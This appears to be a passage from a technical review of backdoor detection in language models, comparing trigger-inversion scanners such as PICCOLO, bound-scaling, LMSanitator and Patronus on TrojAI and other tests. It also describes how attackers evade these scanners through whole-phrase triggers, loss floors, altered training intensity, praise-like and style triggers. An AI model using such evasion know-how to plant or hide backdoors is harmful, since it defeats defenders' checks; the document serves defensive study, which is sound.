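The continuous search adds free embedding vectors to the input, one at a time. Each vector starts at zero, and Adam adjusts it for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. The search uses the same 5 percent stopping rule. It never converts the vectors to tokens, so it can report a backdoor and a target label but not any trigger words.

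The tests cover four language models fine-tuned for two tasks, the sentiment of SST-2 reviews and seven topics from Yahoo Answers. The triggers are "Tell me seriously" and "mb", with wrong labels or clean-label poisoning. Each setting has ten backdoored models, and each pairing of a language model with a task has ten clean ones. For the Qwen models, the search uses only the roughly 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000, on the grounds that other scripts would look suspicious in an English task. A detection counts only if the target label is correct. Added up over all the published tables, the results are:

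| Search | Backdoored models caught (of 480) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens, no penalty | 14 | 76 |
| Real tokens with penalty | 448 | 5 |
| Free embeddings with penalty | 412 | 10 |

The first two rows differ only in the penalty, which has a very large effect. This is the best evidence so far that a scanner's main obstacle can be natural triggers rather than the discreteness of text. However, these two tasks suit the penalty well because sentiment and topic words are strongly tied to their labels.

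The penalty also helps recover the trigger, though some of the published figures look unreliable. The results without the penalty are identical for Qwen3-4B on both tasks and for Flan-T5-small on topics, which suggests a copying error. Flan-T5-small and Qwen3-0.6B also share an identical row on sentiment. In the three remaining combinations of model and task, the discrete search recovered 271 of 300 tokens of "Tell me seriously" with the penalty and 69 without it.

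Recovering the words is slow, at 1,400 minutes for a two-label model against 20 for the continuous search. If scoring every single token once takes time $\mathcal{T}$, a search up to length $m$ with $K$ labels takes about

$$K\Big(\mathcal{T}+20\,\mathcal{T}\sum_{j=2}^{m}j\Big)$$

For three tokens and two labels, this is $202\,\mathcal{T}$, almost all of which is spent extending the 20 sequences. The time grows in proportion to the number of labels, so seven labels would take nearly three and a half days per model at the same speed.

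### Triggers made of praise

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. In ten Qwen3-0.6B models with the trigger "magnificent" and the target label "positive", the discrete search caught all ten and the continuous search caught eight. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", neither search caught any. A penalty thus creates a milder form of the blacklist's dilemma, because anything that suppresses decoys can also suppress a trigger that looks like one.

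The stronger attack also makes other positive words more effective as triggers. Twenty such words, including "outstanding" and "delightful", had a median ASR of 42 percent in the "fabulous magnificent" models, compared with 13 percent in the "Tell me seriously" models. *CSO-LLM* argues that this makes the attack less stealthy. ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place, also caught both trigger words at run time, but it reduced clean accuracy by 4 percent. The buyer would need to be running such a filter already, because the scan would have marked the model as clean.

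### A verdict without any text

The continuous search flagged only 10 of 80 clean models, although its solutions need not resemble any text. This seems to contradict the earlier bound-scaling results of Shen and colleagues, whose search without temperature reduction flagged 42 of 60 clean models. They attribute such false positives to the model's undefined behaviour away from real tokens.

Shen and colleagues search for any point that flips the samples, and nearly every model has one. *CSO-LLM* favours points that flip the samples without moving the inner layer towards the target class. In a clean model, the later layers should recognise "positive" mainly by the features of positive reviews, so suppressing these features should leave few ways to flip the label, whereas a backdoor provides another. This reasoning about the inner layer applies whether or not the input is text.

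It is not a guarantee, because a free vector may also produce activations that the later layers never received in training, and training did not define their response to those either. Other differences may have kept false alarms low. The continuous search adds vectors one by one instead of optimising ten positions at once. Adam's small steps can move each coordinate by only about 1 in total, which may keep the search in a limited region, depending on the scale of the model's embeddings. The procedure for choosing $\lambda$ also favours values that give few false alarms with this search.

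*CSO-LLM* reports no results for a continuous search without the penalty, which would be the most direct test of the penalty's effect. If such a search flagged most clean models, that would show that the penalty prevents those false positives.

The continuous search also missed 68 backdoored models, compared with 32 for the discrete search. Possible reasons are the freedom of its vectors and the form of the penalty. With $\lambda=30$, lowering $C_t$ by 0.07 improves the score as much as the entire range of $M_t$. A free vector can therefore get a very good score by moving the activations away from the target class, even if it flips few samples, and the detector then records a small margin. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their image detector by counting negative similarities as zero, but the formula in *CSO-LLM* does not do this.

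A positive result from the continuous search shows that the model is statistically more like backdoored models than clean ones, but it gives the defender no phrase to test on other texts or block at run time. She also cannot tell whether an attacker planted the behaviour or the model learned to respond to a word like "tomatoes" from its data, since either kind of trigger could flip the label without resembling the target class.

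She can use it to decide which models to run the longer search on. Suppose she has 100 two-label models, ten of them backdoored, and both searches perform as in the published tests. The continuous search would flag about 20, including eight or nine of the backdoored ones. Running the discrete search on those 20 would bring the total to about 21 days on one processor, compared with 97 days for all 100.

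## Measured accuracy on planted backdoors

The largest tests of PICCOLO and bound-scaling are those their developers published in 2022, mostly on TrojAI models. About half the models in these tests have a backdoor, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

### PICCOLO, GBDA and T-Miner

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored. TrojAI rounds 5 to 7 supplied 3,256 of these. The group trained the rest, using two published attacks and the benchmark of an older scanner, T-Miner. (The detailed results cover 185 fewer models. The missing ones appear to be nominally clean models from round 5, so the group probably left out most of the models that were contaminated in packaging.)

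The table gives the accuracy of PICCOLO and two other scanners. The ranges cover different language models and, for the two attacks, different datasets too.

| Models | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 test set (sentiment) | 0.858–0.885 | 0.694–0.764 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Round 6 test set (sentiment) | 0.896–0.917 | 0.646–0.750 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Round 7 test set (named entities) | 0.854–0.927 | not run | not run |
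| Small recurrent networks (Yelp reviews) | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.883 |
| Hidden Killer attack | 0.90–1.00 | not run | not run |
| Combination Lock attack | 0.90–0.95 | not run | not run |

On the 480 models of the round 6 test set, PICCOLO made 45 mistakes and GBDA made 145. Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA themselves, so some of this gap could come from a poor adaptation. But on the recurrent networks it did almost as well as PICCOLO, missing only one more backdoor. The adaptation therefore seems to work as intended on simple models and to fail on transformers.

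An accuracy of 0.9 on a test set where half the models are backdoored is less reassuring when backdoors are rare. In round 6, PICCOLO caught 89 percent of the backdoored models and flagged 7.5 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, scanning 1,000 models of which ten were backdoored would give about nine correct detections and 74 false alarms.

T-Miner, which Ahmadreza Azizi and colleagues published in 2021, trains a text generator for each suspect model. The generator receives random strings of words and learns to change them as little as possible while making the suspect model misclassify them. T-Miner then collects the few hundred words that the generator inserts most often, and reports a backdoor if any of them has a high ASR. Unlike PICCOLO and bound-scaling, T-Miner needs no clean samples. But on the "immensity" model, the generator inserted words such as "minority", "concord" and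 "robbers", and the best of these three had an ASR of only 0.3.

T-Miner was slow, so Liu and colleagues ran it on only 200 of the round 6 test models. It missed 91 of the 100 backdoored ones and flagged five of the 100 clean ones. Its accuracy was near 0.5 because it almost never reported a backdoor.

The length of the trigger makes a large difference to all three scanners. This table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each one caught, leaving out models with several triggers:

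| Trigger | PICCOLO, round 5 | GBDA, round 5 | T-Miner, round 5 | PICCOLO, round 6 | GBDA, round 6 | T-Miner, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 96 | 75 | 30 | 93 | 83 | 20 |
| Word | 83 | 53 | 21 | 90 | 80 | 11 |
| Phrase | 68 | 41 | 3 | 84 | 61 | 6 |

PICCOLO does worst on the phrase triggers in round 5. The trigger in nineteen models was a 31-word sentence about an "Outside Context Problem", and PICCOLO missed most of those models.

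PICCOLO finds the Hidden Killer and Combination Lock backdoors even though it searches for words, while Hidden Killer's trigger is a sentence structure and Combination Lock's is a set of synonym substitutions. Liu and colleagues explain this by counting phrases in Hidden Killer's training data, where "when you" appears three times in the 6,921 clean samples and 120 times in the poisoned ones. A classifier can therefore learn to react to the words that come with the structure, and PICCOLO can find those words.

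### Leaderboard scores

Each team on the TrojAI leaderboard tuned its own software, which avoids the problem of badly adapted competitors. Teams submitted a probability that each model had a backdoor and were ranked by cross-entropy. Answering 50 percent every time gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, and IARPA's goal was half that, 0.3465.

The leaderboard also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Liu and colleagues report these test-set results:

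| Round | PICCOLO, cross-entropy | Best rival, cross-entropy | PICCOLO, AUC | Best rival, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.252 | 0.936 | 0.958 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.919 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.330 | 0.920 | 0.908 |

PICCOLO came first in rounds 6 and 7. Liu and colleagues write that it was the only entry to meet IARPA's goal in both rounds. Their figures show that a rival also met the goal in round 7, so the claim is true only if it means that no other entry met the goal in both.

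The organisers kept a second hidden set, the holdout set, which helps show whether a team has tuned its software too closely to the test set. PICCOLO's AUC fell from 0.943 on the test set to 0.918 on the holdout set in round 6, and from 0.920 to 0.917 in round 7. Both drops are small, and PICCOLO still had the best scores.

Round 5 is a poor test of trigger inversion. Many of its hidden models have the same triggers as the training models, so a classifier trained on the labelled models can learn what those triggers do and recognise them. Liu and colleagues believe the best rival entries worked this way. Their own round 5 entry also added a trained classifier to PICCOLO, so its AUC of 0.936 does not measure PICCOLO alone. The accuracies in the first table were measured without that classifier.

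### Bound-scaling against four other searches

Shen and colleagues ran bound-scaling on 1,548 models from rounds 6 to 8. (Their introduction gives the number as 1,584.) They compared it with UAT, ASCC, T-Miner and a genetic algorithm. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, with the average scan time per model in brackets:

| Search | Round 6, sentiment | Round 7, named entities | Round 8, question answering |
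|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-scaling | 0.954 (202 s) | 0.916 (599 s) | 0.905 (532 s) |
| UAT | 0.854 (251 s) | 0.897 (718 s) | 0.783 (613 s) |
| ASCC | 0.766 (209 s) | 0.686 (640 s) | 0.695 (563 s) |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.798 (1,736 s) | 0.638 (3,720 s) | 0.667 (4,310 s) |
| T-Miner | 0.520 (3,076 s) | not run | not run |

Bound-scaling clearly leads on sentiment and question answering. On sentiment it made about 22 mistakes in 480 models, compared with about 70 for UAT. On named entities it leads UAT by only 1.9 points, or about seven models out of 360, which could easily be chance.

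UAT's result on named entities is strong for a 2019 method that uses no relaxation. It might have matched bound-scaling on this task if it had used more than one candidate token per step.

The genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients, keeps a population of candidate triggers, changes them at random and carries the more successful ones into the next generation. Shen and colleagues gave it 300 candidates and ten generations, so it tried roughly 3,000 strings per run, a tenth of the number of tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Its low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against gradient-free search in general. Because it was slow, they ran it on only about a third of the models. They ran T-Miner on only 248 sentiment models.

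Bound-scaling was also tested on three other attacks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. Its accuracy was 0.95 on Hidden Killer, 1.00 on Combination Lock and 0.875 on SOS, which trains a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

### How the thresholds affect the comparison

PICCOLO uses the same two cut-offs for every task, while Shen and colleagues fitted bound-scaling's cut-off separately for each task, using a quarter of the labelled training models (only 12 for sentiment). They also included those 12 when they measured accuracy on the training set, so the test-set figures are more reliable.

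A cut-off set using 12 models gave 95 percent accuracy on 480 others, but all of these models came from the same process. A buyer who downloads an unfamiliar model has no labelled set of similar models to use for setting a cut-off.

For the three further attacks, Shen and colleagues set the loss cut-off at 0.3 for Hidden Killer and Combination Lock but at 1 for SOS, apparently after seeing the losses of the models they were scoring. A buyer would not know which attack to expect and would have to use one cut-off for all three, which would probably lower the accuracy on at least one of them.

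This also makes it hard to say whether bound-scaling is better than PICCOLO. On the round 6 test set, bound-scaling has an accuracy of 0.954, against 0.907 for PICCOLO, but the bound-scaling cut-off was fitted to that task. On round 7, the accuracies are 0.916 and 0.898, measured on slightly different numbers of models. Neither paper includes a side-by-side test of the two scanners.

### Scan times

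Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO takes 279 seconds to scan a DistilBERT sentiment model and 513 seconds to scan a GPT one, while T-Miner takes 2,829 and 3,341 seconds. For named-entity recognition models, PICCOLO takes between 343 and 537 seconds, depending on the language model.

At these speeds, scanning the 480 test models of round 6 takes about 27 hours with bound-scaling, 53 hours with PICCOLO and 17 days with T-Miner. The first two figures come from separate papers, so they may not be strictly comparable. Shen and colleagues used a single Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 with 24 GB of memory, which a small laboratory could afford.

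Named-entity models have many more label pairs to search than sentiment models, but bound-scaling takes only three times as long on them because it drops most pairs early.

### A re-test by a rival team

Both 2022 papers test their own group's scanner. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, tested PICCOLO on sentiment, named-entity and question-answering models from TrojAI round 9. Some of these researchers belonged to a competing TrojAI team, so they had no reason to favour PICCOLO, though they had a new detector of their own to promote.

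Lyu and colleagues ran PICCOLO with its default settings and found an AUC of 0.87 on sentiment models and 0.72 on named-entity models. PICCOLO had reached 0.92 on the round 7 leaderboard, which also used named-entity models. The 0.72 is very uncertain because it comes from only 46 models, 16 of them backdoored. Still, the lower scores suggest that PICCOLO may need tuning by its developers to do as well as it did in the competition. T-Miner scored 0.50, which agrees with the earlier results, but they could run it on only 19 models.

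Lyu and colleagues' own detector, TABDet, had an AUC of 0.98 on sentiment, 0.86 on named entities and 0.93 on question answering. It inserts 62,599 five-word phrases from Google Books into eight clean texts, at two positions in each, and records the model's outputs, without searching for a trigger. Most phrases have no effect, but a few resemble the trigger closely enough to change a backdoored model's outputs. TABDet summarises the outputs, with emphasis on extreme values, and passes the summary to a small classifier that they trained on 210 labelled models from the same round.

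These scores show that a detector can beat PICCOLO without inverting triggers if it has labelled models that resemble the suspect one. They are weak evidence of how TABDet would do on a model from a different source. TABDet's performance also depends heavily on the choice of phrases. When it used 24,267 two-word phrases instead, its AUC on sentiment fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

### Detecting a backdoor and recovering its trigger

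All the figures so far measure whether a scanner correctly labels a model as clean or backdoored, not whether it finds the attacker's trigger words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li et al.) and the later paper *CSO-LLM* both claim that earlier inversion methods were never shown to recover the true trigger.

Liu and colleagues found that PICCOLO's top ten words included at least one planted word for 10 of the 12 backdoored DistilBERT models and 6 of the 12 GPT models in the round 6 training set. GBDA's top ten included one for one DistilBERT model and three GPT models, and T-Miner's for none.

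Luck cannot explain PICCOLO's ranks, because a random ranking of its 7,000 dictionary words would put at least one word of a seven-word trigger in the top ten only about 1 percent of the time. Combination Lock also provides some evidence. In eight models with this backdoor, PICCOLO found 17 words with an ASR of 1.0, and Liu and colleagues confirmed that the attack had used these words as substitutes when it poisoned the training data.

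The case made by Li and colleagues is much stronger for whole phrases. The ranking uses only the best-ranked word of each trigger, so a model counts as a success even if PICCOLO ranks the other six words in the thousands. Liu and colleagues do not say how often PICCOLO recovers a complete phrase. Shen and colleagues report that bound-scaling reached the planted trigger on one question-answering model, but give no recovery rate for the other models. In the *CSO-LLM* tests, PICCOLO detected most of the models with a three-word trigger but recovered few of the trigger's tokens.

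An experiment by Lyu and colleagues helps explain how a scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the full trigger. In their backdoored sentiment models, inserting the full trigger reduced accuracy from 97 to 2 percent, and inserting only two words from a longer trigger still reduced it to 20 percent. Finding such a fragment is therefore good evidence of a backdoor.

### Results from the whole TrojAI programme

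Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competition rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis, the main alternative, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is faster and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set, but on large models the backdoor changes too small a part of the weights to stand out.

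They list the results of three teams under trigger inversion. These are the AUCs for the text rounds:

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| 6, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| 7, named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| 8, question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| 9, all three tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Large language models (2024) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

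Purdue, the group behind PICCOLO and bound-scaling, had very steady results. Indiana's were much worse after round 5. In round 6, Indiana's cross-entropy was 0.79, higher than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Trigger inversion therefore did not guarantee a good result, and its success on text depended largely on Purdue's methods.

Liu and colleagues report that the best rivals to PICCOLO in rounds 6 and 7 had AUCs of 0.919 and 0.908. Both scores differ from Indiana's, so these rivals probably used other kinds of detector, most likely trained classifiers. If so, the best inversion entry beat the best alternative by 0.024 and 0.012, respectively. This supports the conclusion of Reese and colleagues, but the advantage on text classifiers was small.

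They also list weaknesses of inversion. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, can need a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label. The last weakness did not cause much trouble for PICCOLO on text, where it detected 93 percent of the round 5 models with more than one trigger and 83 percent of those with a single trigger. Liu and colleagues point out that PICCOLO only has to find one of the triggers, although the triggers in these models may not all have shared a target label.

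The 2024 round used generative models instead of classifiers, and neither of the two entries with perfect scores used a relaxed search for the trigger. Purdue's entry, BAIT, searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that text and checks whether the model then assigns unusually high probability to its continuation, whatever the prompt. SRI's method looks for sequences the model seems to have memorised by measuring how much the beginning of a sequence raises the probability of the rest.

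The Purdue group also compared BAIT with five older searches on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, and the older searches, which included GBDA, UAT and bound-scaling, averaged 0.61. The older searches had to find a 10-token trigger and a 20-token output together, which is far harder than finding a trigger for one of two labels. The group again adapted the baselines itself, but this time one of them, bound-scaling, was its own method.

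## Conditions under which the search misses a planted backdoor

Most of the backdoors in these tests have a short, fixed phrase as the trigger and a label as the target, and the phrase gives a very low loss. PICCOLO and bound-scaling rely on all of this, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that lacks some of it. The loss may be too high for the scanner to recognise, or low only for the exact phrase. The attacker may also plant the backdoor in a language model that has no labels yet, or use a style of writing as the trigger. (A word missing from PICCOLO's dictionary can also escape it, as the tests with larger dictionaries showed.)

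### Triggers that work only as a whole

In ordinary backdoored models, part of the trigger phrase often activates the backdoor, so a search can succeed without finding the whole phrase. The SOS attack prevents this by adding training texts that contain only part of the phrase and keep their correct labels, so that only the complete phrase activates the backdoor.

Requiring every trigger token to be present makes the search much harder. Suppose the trigger has three tokens and the search fills ten positions from BERT's vocabulary. If any one of the three tokens is enough, roughly one in 1,000 random strings activates the backdoor. If all three must be present, in any order, about one in 40 billion does. A gradient search does not pick strings at random, but it depends on partial successes to guide it, and SOS trains the model not to activate the backdoor when only part of the trigger is present.

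Shen and colleagues regard SOS as an attack tailored to bound-scaling, because SOS shrinks the region of low loss around the trigger. With SOS, the losses of clean and backdoored models were much closer together than with the other attacks, so the scanner's accuracy of 0.875 depended on the higher loss cut-off of 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a target probability of about 37 percent, so some strings counted as evidence of a backdoor may have flipped fewer than half of the samples.

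Liu and colleagues did not test PICCOLO on SOS. PICCOLO's test of single words and pairs should fail for any SOS trigger of three or more words, which would leave only the discriminativity analysis.

### A floor under the loss

Training normally keeps lowering the loss on triggered texts long after the model has started giving them the target label. Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who stops at a floor, so that the trigger never reaches the very low loss that bound-scaling looks for. For each floor and each of three tasks, they trained ten backdoored models and mixed them with ten clean ones. The ranges below are across tasks:

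| Loss floor | Target probability at the floor | Detection accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.53 |

With the highest loss floor, the scanner does little better than guessing, but the trigger works only about half the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker will struggle to combine a high attack success rate with a moderate loss.

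The last row is weaker support for this than it appears. A floor of 1 lets training stop at a target probability of 37 percent, which is too low to change the label in a two-class task. The test setup therefore made a fall in ASR almost inevitable, at least for the sentiment models.

The row for 0.5 is more informative, because a probability of 61 percent is enough to flip a review. With this floor, the attack kept an ASR of about 80 percent or more, and the scanner misjudged three or four models out of 20, compared with one or two without a floor. A difference of two models could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much better an attacker can evade the scanner by accepting a slightly lower ASR.

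### Training the backdoor more or less intensively

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* examines a simpler way to evade detection that leaves the training objective unchanged. The study varied how intensively a model learns from the poisoned texts by changing their share of the training data, the learning rate and the length of training. Its "moderate" setting resembles the usual benchmarks. "Conservative" training uses fewer poisoned texts and a lower learning rate, and stops once the backdoor works reasonably well, while "aggressive" training continues far beyond that point.

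The researchers planted three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure) in film-review and hate-speech classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa-base. They scanned the models with PICCOLO, bound-scaling and a third detector that uses statistics of the weights. This gave 18 comparisons for each change in intensity.

Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Conservative training was more effective at evading PICCOLO, and aggressive training at evading bound-scaling. The count may understate the effect, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training, which left little room for its detection rate to fall.

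The poor baseline detection is surprising, since the same study found that PICCOLO caught 81 percent of the backdoored sentiment models from TrojAI round 9 and bound-scaling caught 69 percent. The researchers used the scanners as released, so settings that suit TrojAI models may not suit these models. The changes between training intensities are therefore better evidence than the absolute detection rates.

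#### Why the scanners missed these models

The study plots the loss around the true trigger for models with a sentence trigger. After conservative training, the loss still slopes towards the trigger and can guide a search, but it is about 5.0 at the trigger, too high for a scanner to accept. After aggressive training, the gradient is almost zero in a large area around the trigger. The study attributes this to overfitting, in which the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs.

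A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the published ASRs. In a two-class task, any sample that moves to the target label has a loss below 0.69. The lowest ASR in the study is 74 percent. At that rate, the remaining samples would need an average loss of at least 17 to bring the overall average to 5.0, which corresponds to a target probability of about one in 30 million. The plot may use a different scale or a different method of inserting the trigger. Still, one would expect a higher loss from a model that learned less from the poisoned texts.

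PICCOLO's misses may have a simpler cause, which is that a word or pair must flip at least 19 of 20 samples to pass its test. After conservative training, the true trigger had an average attack success rate of 74 to 79 percent in three of the four settings with a fixed word or sentence. Even at 79 percent, the chance of flipping at least 19 of 20 samples is about 6 percent. PICCOLO would therefore usually reject the true trigger at this step and have to rely on its discriminativity analysis.

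#### What evasion costs the attacker

These are the ASRs in percent, with film reviews first and hate speech second:

| Training | Word | Sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 75, 79 | 74, 91 | 75, 78 |
| Moderate | 78, 91 | 90, 98 | 75, 88 |
| Aggressive | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 75, 100 |

Accuracy on clean texts stayed between 91 and 95 percent throughout, so a buyer would notice nothing unusual.

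The conservative models fit the claim by Shen and colleagues that a higher loss comes with a lower ASR. Their average ASR is 79 percent, compared with 87 percent for the moderate models. But the drop is small, and an attacker may not need a higher ASR. Someone who wants abusive posts to pass a filter could try again when one fails.

Aggressive training is a bigger problem for the claim, because it made bound-scaling less effective while the ASR stayed the same or rose. Strictly, the claim covers attackers who keep the loss moderate, and aggressive training presumably makes the loss at the trigger very low. The scanner misses these backdoors because it cannot find the trigger, rather than because it finds and rejects it. The claim can therefore be true of the loss and still give a buyer little reassurance. The SOS models already suggested this, since their triggers had an ASR of 92 percent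 and a loss that was harder to tell from a clean model's.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* covers only one language model, and its controlled tests measure only missed backdoors. A scanner with looser cut-offs would probably catch more of the conservative models, but it would also flag more clean ones. Looser cut-offs would not help much with the aggressive models if the search never gets near the trigger.

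### Backdoors planted before there are any labels

Many developers download a pretrained encoder (a language model that turns text into vectors) and train a small classifier on top of it. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder by tying a trigger to an output vector. The attacker cannot predict which label a later classifier will give that vector, so he usually plants several triggers with very different vectors and hopes that one of them gets the label he wants.

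A scanner that examines the encoder has no label to search for. Shen and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on the encoder and then applying bound-scaling to that classifier. Wei and colleagues tried this approach with PICCOLO instead. They planted six backdoors in each of 12 encoders, trained a four-topic news classifier on each encoder, and ran PICCOLO five times per topic. It converged in only 8 of the 240 runs and found none of the planted triggers. The words it found were ordinary adversarial examples.

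The search misses these triggers partly because the low-loss region around them is small and surrounded by steep peaks, so a search that starts elsewhere is unlikely to enter it. The classifier does have a target label, but searching for that label gives little guidance towards the trigger.

This was a somewhat unfair test of PICCOLO. Wei and colleagues removed the discriminativity analysis, an important part of the scanner, because it assumes that the backdoor is in the classifier. But removing it cannot explain why the search failed to find the triggers, since the analysis comes after the search.

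The researchers did not run bound-scaling. They argue that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out local minima, which does not help if the search never finds the global minimum. This understates the difference, because the temperature changes in bound-scaling also change the path of the search. Bound-scaling may well fail on these backdoors too, but this experiment does not show that.

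#### Searching for an abnormal output

LMSanitator, the scanner that Wei and colleagues built, uses two properties of these backdoors. A trigger moves the encoder's output much further than an ordinary word does, and it moves the outputs of different texts to almost the same place. The scanner therefore inserts a few trainable embeddings $v$ at a random position in clean texts and minimises

$$-\lambda_D\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{MSE}\big(f(x,v),\,f(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{div}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}\;+\;\lambda_P\,\mathcal{L}_P$$

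$f(x)$ is the encoder's output for the clean text, and $f(x,v)$ is its output with the embeddings inserted. MSE is the mean squared difference between these outputs, and the minus sign makes the search increase it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is lower when different texts give similar outputs. $\mathcal{L}_P$ steers the search away from abnormal outputs it has already found, so repeated searches can find several backdoors.

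LMSanitator's search can fail to converge. With a single backdoor in RoBERTa-large, it succeeded only about once in 20 attempts, because most of the loss surface is flat. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times from different embeddings. It also uses a large learning rate until the gradient becomes strong, then cuts it to a hundredth of that value.

With 20 attempts per encoder, LMSanitator found at least one planted vector in each of the 12 encoders on which PICCOLO failed, and 33 of the 72 vectors in total. In a larger test with 480 clean and 480 backdoored encoders, it was 92.8 percent accurate. It missed 40 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 29 clean ones, about 6 percent of the clean set. It also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face.

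Wei and colleagues tuned the settings for each architecture on five backdoored models of their own. A defender can do the same because the attack does not depend on a later task, but the defender's backdoored models may not match the attacker's.

#### Going back to words

A defender who knows the abnormal vector can watch for it at run time, as long as the encoder does not change. LMSanitator is meant for prompt-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors for each task and leaves the encoder unchanged. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patronus* that ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and therefore its outputs, so a stored vector may no longer match. Fine-tuning does not change the trigger word, which is a good reason to recover it.

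Their scanner searches for several triggers at once, eight by default. It inserts each candidate into clean texts and compares the outputs, including those of the texts with nothing inserted. Texts with the same candidate should have similar outputs, and all other pairs should differ. The loss that expresses this is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

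where $z_i$ is the output for text $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ is the set of other texts with the same candidate. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Patronus uses real tokens throughout and chooses replacements with HotFlip's gradient estimate, so it has no relaxation gap. For words of several tokens, it uses PICCOLO's word encoding, again with a dictionary of 7,000 words, so it cannot find such a word outside that dictionary.

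Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored encoders with one round of searching, but it did not recover every trigger even after five. By then it had found 99 to 100 percent of the single-token triggers and 77 to 86 percent of the triggers that were longer words, depending on the attack. After 100 rounds, LMSanitator had found 90 to 93 percent of the single-token triggers and 61 to 76 percent of the longer ones.

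Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker result for words to the backdoor spreading over several tokens, which dilutes the gradient. The linear estimate probably also contributes, since replacing a word can change six embeddings at once and the estimate leaves out their interactions.

Replacing real tokens also worked reasonably well for UAT, but these results are much better. The new loss probably helps, because it targets the unusual outputs that the attacker trained the encoder to produce. The task is also easier in one respect, since each planted trigger is a single token or word. A defender could test every token in BERT's vocabulary directly, so a comparison with that search would show how much the gradient helps.

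Patronus flagged none of 15 clean encoders, but with so few encoders, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18 percent. In backdoored encoders, the attacker had planted only about half of the triggers that Patronus reported. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to side effects of planting several triggers together, and find that the encoder's outputs for these extra words resemble its outputs for texts with more than one planted trigger. The extra words do not change whether the model is flagged, but a filter that blocked all of them would also catch some innocent texts.

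Both groups tested attackers who know about the defence, and adapting to it made most of the attacks much less effective. Wei and colleagues trained encoders whose outputs vary more when the trigger is present. In one series of tests, LMSanitator's detection rate fell to 3 percent, but the ASR also fell, to 41 percent. At a weaker setting, however, half of the models escaped detection with an ASR of 78 percent. The trigger then often changed the label, but not to one particular label, which would suit an attacker who only wants to cause errors.

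### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can also be a property of the whole text, such as a poetic style or an unusual sentence structure. The attacker rewrites each text to give it that property, so two triggered texts may have no distinctive word in common. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2024) calls such backdoors dynamic. A search for one string that flips the labels of many texts can detect them only if some words happen to occur with the style or structure.

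Researchers disagree about how often the search misses Hidden Killer, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. PICCOLO and bound-scaling both had an accuracy of at least 0.90 on it in their developers' tests. Zeng and colleagues argue that such results depend on which clean samples the scanner receives. By their calculation, a random draw has less than a 5 percent chance of giving samples on which fixed words reach an ASR of 0.8, and choosing better samples would require knowing the trigger. In their own tests on film reviews, the dataset that Shen and colleagues used, PICCOLO caught 5 to 10 percent of the models with this kind of backdoor and bound-scaling caught 8 to 33 percent. Zeng and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave each scanner its best results with at most 10 percent false alarms, so poor cut-offs cannot explain the low figures. However, they scored PICCOLO by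 the ASR of its words, which leaves out the discriminativity analysis. Liu and colleagues found that "when you" is far more common in the poisoned texts, which may explain the earlier success but does not show that it is reliable. Scanning the same models repeatedly with different clean samples would help settle the disagreement.

The results for other dynamic triggers also vary a great deal. Zeng and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by machine-written continuations, by style and by sentence structure, using two language models and four datasets. The table gives the average percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught over these eight combinations:

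| Trigger | PICCOLO | Bound-scaling | CLIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 38 | 68 | 97 |
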